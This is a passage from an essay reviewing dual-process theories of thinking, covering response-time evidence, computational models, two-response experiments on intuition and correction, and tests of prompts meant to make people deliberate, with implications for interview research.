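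Evans and Stanovich had tried to answer this objection in advance by arguing that working memory is too scarce to govern most behaviour, yet abstract thought is impossible without it. Kruglanski could accept both claims, because they show that some thinking uses much more working memory than other thinking does, which is compatible with a difference of degree. So he is largely right about the default-interventionist model. It describes the order of two stages, and that order could be the same whether the stages differ in kind or only in degree. The case for two kinds has to come from other evidence, such as the brain imaging.

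### Slow answers and close choices

Many researchers have treated a quick answer as intuitive and a slow one as deliberate. This is questionable even if there are two kinds of thinking, because one process can produce both quick and slow answers.

Suppose a man makes a series of choices between keeping some money and giving it to a stranger. Considerations come to mind one at a time, each moving a running total by one point, up for keeping and down for giving. He keeps the money if the total reaches +10 and gives it away if it reaches −10. Psychologists call this kind of process evidence accumulation. Let p be the chance that any one consideration favours keeping, and r = p ÷ (1 − p). The average number of considerations he needs is then

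(10 ÷ (2p − 1)) × (r¹⁰ − 1) ÷ (r¹⁰ + 1)

unless p is exactly 0.5, when the average is 10² = 100.

| Chance that a consideration favours keeping (p) | Average number needed | Time at 50 milliseconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (evenly balanced) | 100 | 5 seconds |
| 0.6 | 48 | 2.4 seconds |
| 0.7 (clearly favours keeping) | 25 | 1.25 seconds |

The evenly balanced choice takes four times as long as the clear one, although the man decides both in the same way.

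Suppose an experimenter gives him 20 choices. In ten of them giving would cost him a lot, so p is 0.7 and he keeps the money nearly every time, after 1.25 seconds on average. The other ten are evenly balanced, and he keeps the money in five and gives it away in the rest, taking 5 seconds on average. His 15 decisions to keep the money average 2.5 seconds, and his five decisions to give average 5 seconds. The experimenter might conclude that selfishness is intuitive and generosity takes deliberation. If the first ten choices had strongly favoured giving instead, the same man would have seemed intuitively generous.

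Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, showed that this happens with real data. They had 25 people make 70 choices between a selfish and a generous division of money. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. But people chose the selfish option 64 per cent of the time, which suggested that the choices on offer favoured it. The researchers then estimated how much each person valued other people's money, and from that how strongly the person preferred one option in each choice. When preferences were equally strong, selfish and generous choices took the same time.

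In data from another experiment, 41 people chose repeatedly between $25 immediately and a larger sum later. Across all trials, choosing the immediate $25 took about as long as choosing the larger sum. When Krajbich and colleagues kept only the trials in which the immediate $25 was especially attractive, taking it looked like the fast, intuitive choice.

Krajbich and colleagues also reran a well-known study of cooperation by Rand, Greene and Nowak. Each member of a group of four received 40 units of money and could contribute to a common pot, which the experimenter doubled and divided equally, so each unit contributed returned half a unit to every member. In the original study, quick responders contributed more, which the researchers took as a sign that cooperation is intuitive. Krajbich and colleagues added versions in which each unit contributed returned 0.9 or 0.3 units to every member.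 Across the three versions, they reproduced, eliminated and reversed the original pattern.

Dual-process theorists have accepted much of this. In a reply called *Commentary*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) agree that nobody should label an answer intuitive just because it was fast. They call this mistake the "labeling fallacy" and point out that Evans and Stanovich had warned against it. They defend a different use of response times, in which the experimenter changes the problem and sees whether people slow down.

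In one problem, Paul belongs to a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors, but his description makes him sound like a doctor. With problems like this, De Neys and Glumicic found that people who gave the answer suggested by the description took about five seconds longer when the group sizes favored the other answer than when they favored the same one. People slowed down whichever answer they gave, so the researchers could treat the delay as a sign of conflict without deciding which answer was intuitive.

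Evidence accumulation can also explain that result, as Pennycook and colleagues admit, because conflicting information makes the options more evenly matched. They think another finding is harder for it to explain. When the groups were less lopsided, say 700 to 300, people who followed the description slowed down less, but response times didn't change for people who followed the group sizes. Pennycook and colleagues explain that these people had to override the stereotype, which was equally strong in both versions, while some of those who followed the description never noticed a conflict, particularly in the less lopsided version. This counts against simple single-process models, but a more elaborate one, in which noticing the conflict is a separate event, might still fit.

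On either view, an interviewer can infer little from one long pause. A man who takes six seconds to answer a question about cameras may be deliberating, or he may be deciding the way he always does and taking longer because he is almost evenly divided. A review, *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, notes that even the faster of two answers may be slow enough to be deliberate. On an extended version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, answers typically took 15 to 35 seconds, and *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* concludes that practically all of them involved some deliberation.

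Random assignment solves part of this problem. If two groups answer the same questions and only one receives a prompt to deliberate, close choices should be equally common in both, so any reliable difference in response time must be due to the prompt. The experimenter still has to find out what people did with the extra time.

### Fitting one model to both kinds of thinking

A theory stated only in words can usually be adjusted to fit a new result, whether it has one process or two. Some researchers have therefore written their theories as equations and compared the predictions with people's choices, response times and confidence.

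In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people choose between two stocks 60 times. Four experts gave each stock a plus or a minus, and the screen showed how often each expert had been right. The researchers told 67 randomly chosen participants to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to decide consciously and take their time.

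In their "parallel constraint satisfaction" model, the experts and stocks form a network. Each has a level of activation between −1 and 1, and all the levels change together. A stock gains activation from experts who favour it, and as it pulls ahead it strengthens those experts in return. When the total input to any member of the network is positive, its level changes according to

new level = 0.9 × old level + input × (1 − old level)

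with a corresponding formula for negative input. The network eventually settles, and the stock with the higher activation wins. This takes longer when the experts disagree.

A setting called P determines how much an expert's record matters. Each expert has a weight of (v − 0.5)ᴾ, where v is the proportion of past forecasts that were right. With P = 1, an expert who was right 80 per cent of the time has six times the weight of one who was right 55 per cent of the time. With P = 1.9, the ratio is about 30. Deliberation could therefore improve people's choices by changing P, without adding a new process.

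In the rival models, people worked step by step. They might add up the forecasts, giving more weight to better experts, or count the pluses, or follow the best expert who favoured one stock over the other. If deliberation were a different kind of thinking, more people should have used these strategies after being told to take their time.

People told to deliberate took 9.2 seconds per choice, compared with 5.6 for those told to decide intuitively, and made the best choice 91 per cent of the time, compared with 87. They also described their thinking as more conscious. But the network model fitted best for 59 per cent of participants overall, and the mix of best-fitting models didn't differ reliably between the groups. The network model predicted response times and confidence better in the deliberate group than in the intuitive one. People also decided faster when the experts agreed. There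 were always eight forecasts to consider, so adding them up one by one should have taken about the same time whether or not the experts agreed.

The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized shift in strategy but could have missed a smaller one. The task also made few demands on working memory, since all the forecasts stayed on the screen and nobody had to imagine anything contrary to fact. Forst and Glöckner caution that other tasks and other ways of inducing deliberation might engage different processes. Still, they tested the kind of prompt that interviewers like to use. Telling people to think carefully and take their time made them slower and somewhat more accurate, but there was no sign that they had started thinking in a different way.

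The title of a related paper, *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, states a similar conclusion about differences between people. It suggests that, in an accumulation model, people who score high on the Cognitive Reflection Test may start deliberating more readily and require more evidence before they decide.

Stock forecasts have no tempting wrong answer, so a second kind of thinking might not show up in them. In *Computational models of dual system reasoning*, Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025) used data from two-response experiments on reasoning problems that do have one. In these experiments, people answer once under a strict time limit and then again without one, rating their confidence each time. In the paper's "race" models, evidence for the correct answer and evidence for the tempting wrong answer build up separately,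 and people give whichever answer reaches its threshold first.

The researchers compared six versions of the model. The simplest used the same settings for both answers. In others, the speed at which evidence built up, or how strongly one answer suppressed the other, could change for the second answer. In a further group, the changes depended on how confident people had been the first time. They scored each version on how well it fitted the data, with a penalty for extra settings. The simplest version had the best average score and was the best fit for about 70 per cent of individuals. For a minority, a version in which confidence altered the threshold did better.

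Purcell and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they were still checking whether their method could recover known settings. A model with few settings may also fit the output of two different mechanisms reasonably well. But if the results hold up, most people in these experiments reached their second answer in much the same way as their first.

### What an experimenter needs from the theory

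An experimenter can compare more deliberation with less even if the two differ only in degree. Suppose the experimenter randomly assigns people to two groups and asks whether the town should install cameras. One group answers immediately while remembering six digits. The other has two minutes and nothing to remember. If 60 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second say yes, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, then the conditions made a difference of ten points. This is true whichever theory explains the difference. Evans would say that more of the second group deliberated, Kruglanski that they applied harder rules, and someone who favours evidence accumulation that they waited for more evidence.

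In *Two of What?*, Gawronski, Sherman and Trope (2014) distinguish research on which inputs lead to which outputs, and under what conditions, from research on the steps in between. The camera experiment is the first kind. It can use the working definition that Purcell and colleagues find across dual-process research, which counts an answer as intuitive if people can give it under time pressure and while doing a second task. This definition specifies the conditions under which people answer, but not the mental process that produces the answer.

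The experimenter needs a manipulation check to make sure that the second group didn't just wait. The experimenter could test whether a memory task cancels the effect of the extra time, which makes sense on either theory.

Other claims require more than a difference of degree. Calling a particular answer "intuitive" or "deliberate" requires a line between the two, and saying that only deliberation could have produced an answer requires that deliberation can do something intuition cannot. Li and colleagues made a claim of the first sort when they wrote that their chatbot's follow-up questions probe "System 2 style" reasoning. If deliberation is a matter of degree, their transcripts can show only that answers involved more or less deliberation than some comparison, such as the answers of a randomly assigned group that was not asked to elaborate.

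The first step of the inference therefore requires only that people can deliberate about a question to different degrees, which hardly any of the critics deny. The second step requires only that a first answer leave room for more deliberation, even if it already involves some.

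## Whether first answers are intuitive and later answers are corrections

The default-interventionist model implies that people who solve a problem containing a lure think of the lure first and then correct it. Psychologists assumed this for decades with little direct evidence. Frederick had seen 10 cents crossed out in the margins of his test papers, though Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, point out that he never reported how often. Right answers to such problems tend to take longer, and time pressure leads to more mistakes, but both findings would also be expected if people deliberated from the outset and never thought of the lure.

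### The feeling of rightness

In 2011 Valerie Thompson and two colleagues had people judge twice whether the conclusion of each syllogism followed from its premises. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, as quickly as they could, and rated how likely it was to be right. Then they saw the same syllogism again and took as long as they liked to give a final answer. Psychologists call this the two-response design.

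The rating measures what Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, call the feeling of rightness, which is how right the first solution that comes to mind feels. When this feeling is weaker, people rethink for longer and change their answer more often. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, found the same pattern in 40 students who judged 48 syllogisms each. On a seven-point scale, the answers students later changed averaged 3.86, and the answers they kept averaged 5.35. Students spent about 20 seconds rethinking when they changed an answer and 11 seconds when they didn't.

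The feeling of rightness depends heavily on how easily an answer came to mind, and a wrong answer can come easily. Stewart and colleagues confirmed that the feeling depends on how easy it is to think of the answer rather than to enter it. They slowed the computer mouse on half the trials, so that students needed about three seconds longer to enter a first answer they had already thought of. Students' ratings of the feeling hardly changed, from 5.12 with the normal mouse to 5.10 with the slow one. Someone who has said for years that street cameras prevent crime will think of that answer very easily, so they will probably feel little need to reconsider it.

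The students also spent less time rethinking in the second half of the session (10.0 seconds per syllogism, down from 13.7) and changed fewer of their answers (13 per cent, down from 20). If people in interviews behave similarly, they will give later follow-up questions less thought than earlier ones.

People who take longer over a problem may give answers they are less confident in. Ackerman and Thompson describe experiments in which people rated their confidence every few seconds while working on a problem. Early on, people usually answered only when they were confident. Later they lowered their standards, and some gave answers they thought had a 20 per cent chance of being right, even though they could have said "I don't know".

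### Answering under pressure

Thompson's participants rarely changed their answers, which suggested that those who ended up right had been right from the start. But only an instruction to answer quickly had discouraged them from deliberating before their first answer, so Bago and De Neys added a deadline and a memory task. Many later experiments, including *Adieu Bias*, which tested French speakers, use much the same format. A trial goes roughly as follows.

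1. The participant sees four dots in a three-by-three grid for two seconds and has to remember the pattern.
2. The problem appears, and the participant has three seconds to choose an answer.
3. The participant rates their confidence in that answer from 0 to 100.
4. The participant picks out the dot pattern from four alternatives.
5. The problem appears again, and the participant gives a final answer and a second confidence rating, with no time limit.

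The memory task follows from Evans and Stanovich's definition, since remembering the dots occupies the working memory that deliberation requires. The deadline is harder to justify, because no dual-process theory specifies how many seconds deliberation takes. Bago and De Neys asked 52 people to read the problems without solving them and click on an answer at random. This took an average of 2.9 seconds for one kind of problem and 2.6 for the other, so a three-second limit leaves little time for anything but reading and clicking. The researchers discarded trials on which people missed the deadline or forgot the dots.

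The four experiments had 419 participants in all. One used only the instruction to be quick, one added the deadline, one added the memory task, and one added both and continued the memory task until after the final answer. Half of each person's problems had a lure. Some of these were syllogisms in which the conclusion's believability conflicted with its validity. The others resembled the problem about Paul and the nurses. In one, a person from a group of 995 engineers and 5 boxers is described as strong. The right answer is "engineer" and the lure is "boxer".

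A pair of answers can follow four patterns. The table shows how often each occurred on problems with a lure, averaged over the four experiments.

| First answer | Final answer | What the pattern would mean | Group problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | The person didn't deliberate, or deliberated without finding the error | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong | Right | Deliberation corrected an intuition | 10.1% | 6.0% |
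| Right | Right | Intuition had already produced the right answer | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Second thoughts made the answer worse | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Most correct final answers were already correct the first time: 74.8 per cent of those to the group problems and 87.6 per cent of those to the syllogisms. This conflicts with the default-interventionist model, under which people who end up right should mostly have started wrong. Researchers call a correct answer that arises without deliberation a logical intuition.

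The model fits other parts of the table better. The first answer was the lure 67 per cent of the time on the group problems and 54 per cent on the syllogisms. But people corrected a wrong first answer only about 15 per cent of the time on the group problems and 11 per cent on the syllogisms.

With only two options to choose from, some correct first answers must have been lucky guesses. We can estimate how many from the problems without a lure. If everyone either guesses or follows the intuition that the problem is meant to provoke, guessers will be wrong on problems without a lure as often as they are right on problems with one. First answers to group problems without a lure were wrong about 8 per cent of the time, so guessing could explain about 8 of the 33 percentage points of correct first answers to those with a lure. On the syllogisms it could explain about half, or 23 points out of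 46. The finding is therefore solid for the group problems and noticeably weaker for the syllogisms.

Residual deliberation is a less likely explanation for the correct first answers. If it had produced them, they should have been rarer under stricter conditions, but the right-right pattern was at least as common with the memory task as without it.

People were equally and highly confident in both of their answers whether they stuck to the lure or were right both times. When they changed their answer, they had been less confident in the first one and took longer over the second. An interviewer can reasonably take hesitation followed by a change of mind as a sign of deliberation, but a firm answer could reflect either a logical intuition or an uncorrected lure.

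### From puzzles to moral choices

Bago and De Neys later used the design on the bat-and-ball problem, where the case for correction had looked strongest. Many of the people who answered 5 cents after deliberating had already given that answer under a deadline and a memory load. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* similarly reports that, in research on rethinking, the vast majority of analytical final answers had also been the person's first answer.

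Moral choices are closer to the opinions that interviewers ask about. In two-response experiments, people who decide after reflection that they would sacrifice one person to save five have usually given the same answer at first, even though a well-known theory attributes that choice to deliberation, which has to overcome an intuitive horror of killing. De Neys reports a similar pattern for choices between keeping money and sharing it. Researchers have since used the two-response design to study belief in false news, climate change and conspiracy theories.

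Simpler tasks give similar results. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word in ink of a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and have to identify the ink colour. Adults read words automatically, so psychologists had assumed that a right answer requires deliberate control over the urge to respond to the word. In a 2023 study, people gave a first answer within 750 milliseconds while remembering six digits, and then gave a final answer. People without these constraints took 893 milliseconds on average when word and ink disagreed. Even so, those who got the final answer right had often got the first one right too. The same was true of the Flanker task, in which people report the direction of an arrow flanked by arrows pointing the other way.

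Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) ran three two-response experiments on questions that contain a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. The results led the researchers to revise the standard explanation, which was that people who say two are entirely unaware of their mistake and that avoiding it takes deliberate correction.

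Guessing is much less of a problem with creative puzzles, because people have to type the answer. In *Intuitive Insight*, Beucler and De Neys (2026) showed people three words, such as "river", "note" and "account", and asked for a fourth that combines with each (here, "bank"). In two experiments with 100 people each, those who ended with the correct answer had typically already given it as their first answer, under time pressure and a memory load. First answers were more often correct on puzzles that required a narrower search through related words. People whose knowledge of words was more flexibly organised also did better.

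These experiments had longer deadlines, eight seconds in one and six in the other. People who took the test without constraints needed 13.5 seconds on average for a correct answer, but six seconds is still enough to try out a few words. Beucler and De Neys therefore use "intuitive" only as a working term for an answer given under these constraints. One would expect people to find a word that goes with three others from memory alone, so the result is less surprising here than for logic.

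### The case against exclusivity

De Neys drew a broader conclusion from the two-response experiments about an assumption he calls exclusivity. Dual-process theorists have tended to assume that intuition cannot produce certain answers, so anyone who gives them must have deliberated. They apply this assumption to problems in which a tempting answer conflicts with a rule of logic or probability.

In one such problem, people choose a tray and win a prize if they draw a red marble from it. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray offers the better chance, 10 per cent against 9, but people often prefer the large one because it has more red marbles. If exclusivity holds, people can take the ratios into account only by deliberating.

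People who choose the large tray still seem to register the ratios. They tend to be slower and less confident than people given a version with 11 red marbles in the large tray, where the number of red marbles and the ratio favour the same choice. Researchers have found signs of this conflict between number and ratio even when a deadline or memory task limits deliberation, although a few studies have not.

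Handley and colleagues told participants to ignore logic and judge only whether a conclusion was believable. In the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers", the conclusion is true but doesn't follow. People took longer and made more mistakes about believability when it conflicted with logical validity, as it does here. They had no reason to work out the logic, so it presumably affected them without their intending it.

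Deadlines and memory tasks also reduce accuracy less than one would expect if correct answers required deliberation. In one of the largest studies of classic reasoning problems, Lawson, Larrick and Soll found that such constraints lowered accuracy from 62 per cent to 52. Deliberation therefore helped, but people could give most of the right answers without much of it.

De Neys admits that no experiment can refute exclusivity outright. A defender can say that people deliberated briefly within the three seconds, because the theory doesn't specify how much time or spare memory deliberation needs. Tighter deadlines and harder memory tasks usually leave the results unchanged, so this defence is less attractive, but they don't rule it out. De Neys therefore added an argument that doesn't depend on the experiments.

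### What sets deliberation going

If people deliberate only some of the time, something has to prompt them to start. The traditional account is that deliberation monitors intuition and intervenes when the two conflict. But someone whose intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball problem is 10 cents can't notice a conflict with the correct answer, 5 cents, until she has worked it out, and on the exclusive view that takes deliberation. She would already have to be deliberating before the conflict could prompt her to deliberate. De Neys calls this the switch problem and argues that the usual solutions fail.

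One proposal is that people check their intuitions with low-effort deliberation and switch to a more demanding kind when necessary. But if low-effort deliberation can find the right answer, they don't need the demanding kind, and if it can't, they have nothing to compare with the intuition. Another proposal adds a third system that compares the intuitive answer with the deliberate one, but people still have to produce the deliberate answer first. Parallel models avoid the problem by assuming that people deliberate all the time, but Evans and Stanovich objected to the time and effort this would take.

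The remaining possibility is that people who have an intuitive answer deliberate only when someone tells them to. De Neys considers this coherent, but it doesn't explain why some people catch the error in the bat-and-ball problem without help.

De Neys solves this by dropping exclusivity, the assumption that only deliberation can produce the right answer. If intuition can produce both the right answer and the tempting wrong one, the conflict between them can start deliberation, and people can detect that conflict without deliberating. In his model, every intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends mostly on practice. For example, after enough exercises with fractions at school, children may respond to a ratio without working anything out. Some evidence for this comes from people who solved a series of bat-and-ball problems. Few learned to correct themselves, but once they did,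 they immediately began giving the right answer as their first response.

With I₁ and I₂ for the strengths of two competing intuitions, a person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference matters. Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold and stops when U falls below it. De Neys gives no value for the threshold, but suppose it is 0.7 for a woman who hears a question about installing street cameras.

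| Her intuitions | I₁ (for) | I₂ (against) | U | Does she deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly for, weakly against | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | No |
| Strongly for and strongly against | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Strongly for, nothing against | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| Weakly for, nothing against | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| None, because the question is new to her | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |

The model also explains why people often give the lure even when they have a logical intuition. That intuition may be too weak to determine the answer, or even to raise U above the threshold, though it can still make them a little slower and less confident.

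Deliberation in turn changes the strength of the intuitions. If the woman with strong intuitions both ways suppresses her objections until I₂ falls to 0.5, U falls to 0.6 and she stops thinking. She could do this by weighing the objections fairly or by looking for reasons to dismiss them, since De Neys counts such rationalisation as deliberation too. Deliberation can also increase uncertainty. If she looks for a good argument in favour of cameras and can't find one, I₁ may drop from 0.9 to 0.8, which raises U to 1 and keeps her thinking.

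The model is only a sketch, and it is hard to test without measuring the strength of an intuition separately from the answers it is supposed to explain. It also weakens the argument that led to it, because the woman with one weak intuition in favour starts to deliberate although she has no intuition against. Thompson's feeling of rightness works similarly, since an answer that comes with difficulty feels doubtful even if no alternative has come to mind. A theorist could therefore keep exclusivity and say that people deliberate when their first answer feels doubtful. De Neys could reply that this signal would be unreliable, because a lure often feels perfectly right. The signal is indeed unreliable, but that would explain why so many people answer 10 cents. The case against exclusivity therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

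### How much the experiments establish

Dewey, in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, accepts much of De Neys's case but distinguishes between generating an answer and selecting it. Even if intuition generates both 10 cents and 5 cents, people might still select 10 cents intuitively and 5 cents by deliberating. The switch problem would not rule out this exclusivity about selection, because people could detect the conflict between the two answers intuitively and then deliberate to choose one.

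The two-response results also count against this version, at least in its strict form, because people under a deadline both generated the right answer and selected it. Dewey agrees that the results show researchers are often wrong about which answers people select intuitively. But researchers who want to compare intuition with deliberation, for instance by scanning people's brains during each, need some way to sort the answers. Dewey recommends labelling an answer only as more likely to be intuitive or deliberate, and testing whether the label is accurate.

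In Bago and De Neys's data, three out of four correct final answers to the group problems, and seven out of eight to the syllogisms, had also been correct the first time. Without the test, a researcher could have mistaken these answers for corrections. A wrong final answer is much stronger evidence of a wrong first answer, since at least 93 per cent of the wrong final answers to either kind of problem had also been wrong the first time.

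Frederick and his co-author Andrew Meyer remain unconvinced that most correct answers are intuitive. Their 2023 study of the bat-and-ball problem combined 59 experiments with more than 73,000 participants. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd writes in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that both sides agree some people solve the problem without reflection, but disagree about how many do and how they do it.

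Byrd's own research suggests that the number depends on the problem. When he and his colleagues had people think aloud while they worked, the rate of correct answers without reflection ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent. The higher rates came from the bat-and-ball problem, which supports De Neys on the example that matters most to Frederick. Byrd leaves open whether these people were solving the equation very quickly or using a shortcut that happens to work. The same doubt applies to the engineers and boxers, since anyone who picks the bigger group will be right without understanding probability, so some of these answers may not show logical intuition.

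Meyer and Frederick's results also provide strong evidence that second answers are often no better than first ones. Nearly half of the online participants gave 10 cents again even after the researchers told them it was wrong. Meyer told the business school at his university, CUHK, that initial conclusions "can be very sticky", even when people have put very little thought into them.

### First and second replies in an interview

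An interviewer who treats the first reply as gut feeling assumes that the person had no chance to deliberate before giving it. Unlike experimenters, interviewers don't try to prevent deliberation, so someone who reads a chatbot's question about surveillance can think for a minute before typing. Li and colleagues' participants had also just filled in a questionnaire on their topic, so they had already thought about it before their first reply to the chatbot.

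Some first replies are intuitive, but an intuitive reply may be the one the person would give after any amount of reflection, especially if they know the subject well. In the experiments, the people with the best final answers mostly had good first answers, so an interviewer who discounted first answers would have thrown out right answers along with tempting wrong ones.

The second answer is an equally poor guide to considered judgement. People in the two-response experiments repeated their first answer about nine times out of ten, even though they had unlimited time and were explicitly invited to think again, so a repeated answer is weak evidence that someone has reconsidered.

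A changed answer is better evidence that someone deliberated, because people who changed their answers tended to have low confidence in their first answer and to spend longer rethinking it. But about a quarter of the changes on the group problems, and more than a third of those on the syllogisms, were from right to wrong. When someone changes an opinion, the interviewer can't tell whether the change is a correction.

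Asking people how sure they are of their first answer would help the interviewer judge who is likely to rethink it. On both De Neys's and Thompson's accounts, a follow-up question is most likely to prompt rethinking in people who were already undecided. Someone with a strong opinion and no competing intuition has little reason to reconsider, unless the question brings a competing consideration to mind.

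## Which prompts make people deliberate

The third step of the inference is that a follow-up question makes a person deliberate. Psychologists have tried many ways of getting people to deliberate, and some resemble what interviewers do. Making people explain an answer is close to asking "why?", making them wait is close to telling them to take their time, and inviting a second answer is close to asking "are you sure?" Most of the experiments use puzzles with lures, because a higher score is some evidence that people thought harder.

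### Direct comparisons

Some techniques that researchers once relied on don't seem to work. One was to print problems in a hard-to-read font, in the hope of slowing people down. Another was to have people make sentences out of scrambled words that included "reason" and "rational". A third was to show them a picture of Rodin's sculpture *The Thinker*. The early experiments used small samples, and researchers who repeated them with much larger ones couldn't reproduce the effects.

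In 2020 Isler, Yilmaz and Doğruyol compared four more promising techniques, and a combination of two of them, among 1,748 people in Britain. They used a test of four questions that need no arithmetic, including the one about the runner who overtakes the person in second place. One control group went straight to the questions. Another first wrote four sentences describing an object, in case writing itself affected scores.

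Two of the techniques worked. In decision justification, people wrote at least one sentence explaining each answer, and they scored higher than the group that went straight to the questions (d = 0.47). The other technique was a short training in avoiding bias (d = 0.52). It began with three trick questions: how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, whether a man who writes computer programs is more likely to be one of 5 engineers or one of 995 lawyers, and whether sharks or horses kill more people. After each question, people saw the right answer and an explanation of the usual mistake. They then wrote four sentences about what they had learned. People who did both the training and the justification scored hardly any higher (d = 0.54).

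The techniques researchers use most often to prompt deliberation failed. Some people wrote about a time when careful reasoning had led to a good outcome, and others were told to think for at least 20 seconds before each answer. Neither group differed from the control group by more than d = 0.05.

In the delay group, 45 per cent of people answered too soon at least once. Those who always waited averaged 2.70 right answers out of 4, compared with 2.02 for those who didn't. This difference may be due to carefulness rather than the delay, because careful people are more likely both to follow instructions and to solve the problems. People were not randomly assigned to comply, so comparing these two groups loses the benefit of random assignment.

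Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, made waiting compulsory. They randomly assigned 3,667 people to 18 conditions, with about 200 in each. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions: the three problems of the original Cognitive Reflection Test, a syllogism with a believable but invalid conclusion, and a version of the Linda problem. The table covers the eight conditions meant to increase deliberation, and its d values compare each one with the two control groups combined.

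| Technique | What people did | Average score out of 5 | d | Median time on the five questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | Answered the questions, in some cases after describing an object | 2.24 | – | About 90 seconds |
| Long training | Answered three trick questions, read explanations and wrote a summary | 3.17 | 0.58 | 127 seconds |
| Short training | Answered the same trick questions and saw only the right answers | 2.75 | 0.31 | 113 seconds |
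| Decision justification | Wrote an explanation of each answer | 2.55 | 0.19 | 389 seconds |
| Payment | Earned 20 pence for each right answer | 2.53 | 0.18 | 105 seconds |
| Recall | Wrote about a time when careful reasoning had paid off | 2.35 | 0.06 | 109 seconds |
| 20-second delay | Had to wait before answering each question | 2.28 | 0.02 | 139 seconds |
| Instruction to use reason | Read that they should rely on reason rather than emotion | 2.25 | 0.01 | 105 seconds |
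| 10-second delay | Had to wait before answering each question | 2.22 | −0.01 | 100 seconds |

The compulsory delays made no difference, so the failure in 2020 didn't happen only because people ignored the instruction. Isler and Yilmaz caution that a longer delay may help when a question provokes strong feelings. In one experiment they cite, a 15-minute wait made people less likely to reject offers in a bargaining game, possibly because their anger had faded. Letting anger fade would be useful to an interviewer dealing with an angry person, though it is different from getting the person to deliberate.

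The times in the table suggest that slowness is a poor manipulation check. People who had to wait 20 seconds per question spent longer on the test than people who had done the long training, but did no better than the control group. Justifying answers took more than four times as long as simply answering, but much of that time must have been spent typing.

People's own reports of whether they deliberated are also unreliable. After the test, Isler and Yilmaz asked participants how much they had relied on reason and how much on gut feeling. Those told to use reason reported far more reasoning than the control group (d = 0.93), but their scores were practically the same. They may have believed they had reasoned more, or they may have taken the instruction as a hint about what to report (a demand effect). Participants who were paid for right answers or did the short training scored higher than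 the control group but didn't report any more reasoning. So if an interviewer asks someone to think carefully and they later say they did, that is only weak evidence that they deliberated.

### How far to trust the techniques that worked

Decision justification is the closest of these techniques to an ordinary follow-up question, and its effect was much smaller in 2022 than in 2020. At the 2022 effect size (d = 0.19), a randomly chosen person who justified their answers would outscore a randomly chosen member of the control group only about 55 per cent of the time. The two experiments used different puzzles, which may explain the drop. The 2020 questions mostly reward careful reading, so writing an explanation may help simply by making people reread them. The 2022 test included more arithmetic, where rereading doesn't help much.

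Justification was the only technique that reliably reduced wrong answers other than the lure, such as "9 pence" in the bat-and-ball problem. People who justified their answers also chose the lure less often. That drop accounted for about three-quarters of their improvement, but it was small enough to be due to chance. So it isn't certain whether justifying their answers helped people resist a tempting intuition or made them more careful in general.

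Isler and Yilmaz list earlier studies with equally mixed results. In several, giving reasons made people less susceptible to framing effects, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss. In others, justification had no effect, worked only on some tasks or led to worse decisions. Isler and Yilmaz still recommend asking for justification, partly because it is easy to use, but they warn that people asked to justify choices about helping others may give whatever answer looks good. People asked to justify political opinions could easily do the same.

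Training had the largest effect in 2022, but it also resembled the test more than any other technique did. Someone who has just got three trick questions wrong will probably expect the next five to be tricks too, and might look for the catch without becoming more thoughtful about anything else. Isler and Yilmaz acknowledge that the training may have worked so well because it used reasoning problems, as the test did, and they don't know whether it would carry over to other tasks. Neither experiment provides evidence that learning to be suspicious of trick questions, like the one about Moses, makes people think harder about other subjects, such as surveillance cameras.

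Payment is similarly limited, because researchers can't pay people for correct opinions. Even for puzzles, money helps mainly when people already know how to find the answer. Enke and colleagues offered participants in Nairobi the equivalent of a month's salary for right answers. People worked for much longer, and the success rate on the Cognitive Reflection Test rose from about 35 to 48 per cent, but it hardly changed on the other kinds of problem.

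### What people gain from a second answer

Two of Isler and Yilmaz's conditions used the two-response design, in which people answer first under pressure and then again with time to think. People had at most five seconds to give their first answer. For the second, they saw their first answer on the screen and had to spend at least ten seconds deciding whether to keep it. In one of the two conditions, they also had to write down their reasoning at this point.

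Second answers were clearly better than first ones. The average score rose from 1.65 to 2.12 in the standard version and from 1.69 to 2.22 in the version with written reasons (d = 0.51 in both). But the control group, which answered each question once with no time limit, averaged 2.24, so the improvement doesn't by itself show that asking again made people deliberate or that deliberation improved their answers.

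The improvement from first to second answer can be split into two parts:

second − first = (control − first) + (second − control)

The first part is how much people lost by having to hurry, and the second is how much they gained from the whole procedure, compared with people who answered once at their own pace.

| Version | First answer | Second answer | Apparent gain | Lost by hurrying | Gained over the control group |
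|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.65 | 2.12 | 0.47 | 0.59 | −0.12 |
| With written reasons | 1.69 | 2.22 | 0.53 | 0.55 | −0.02 |

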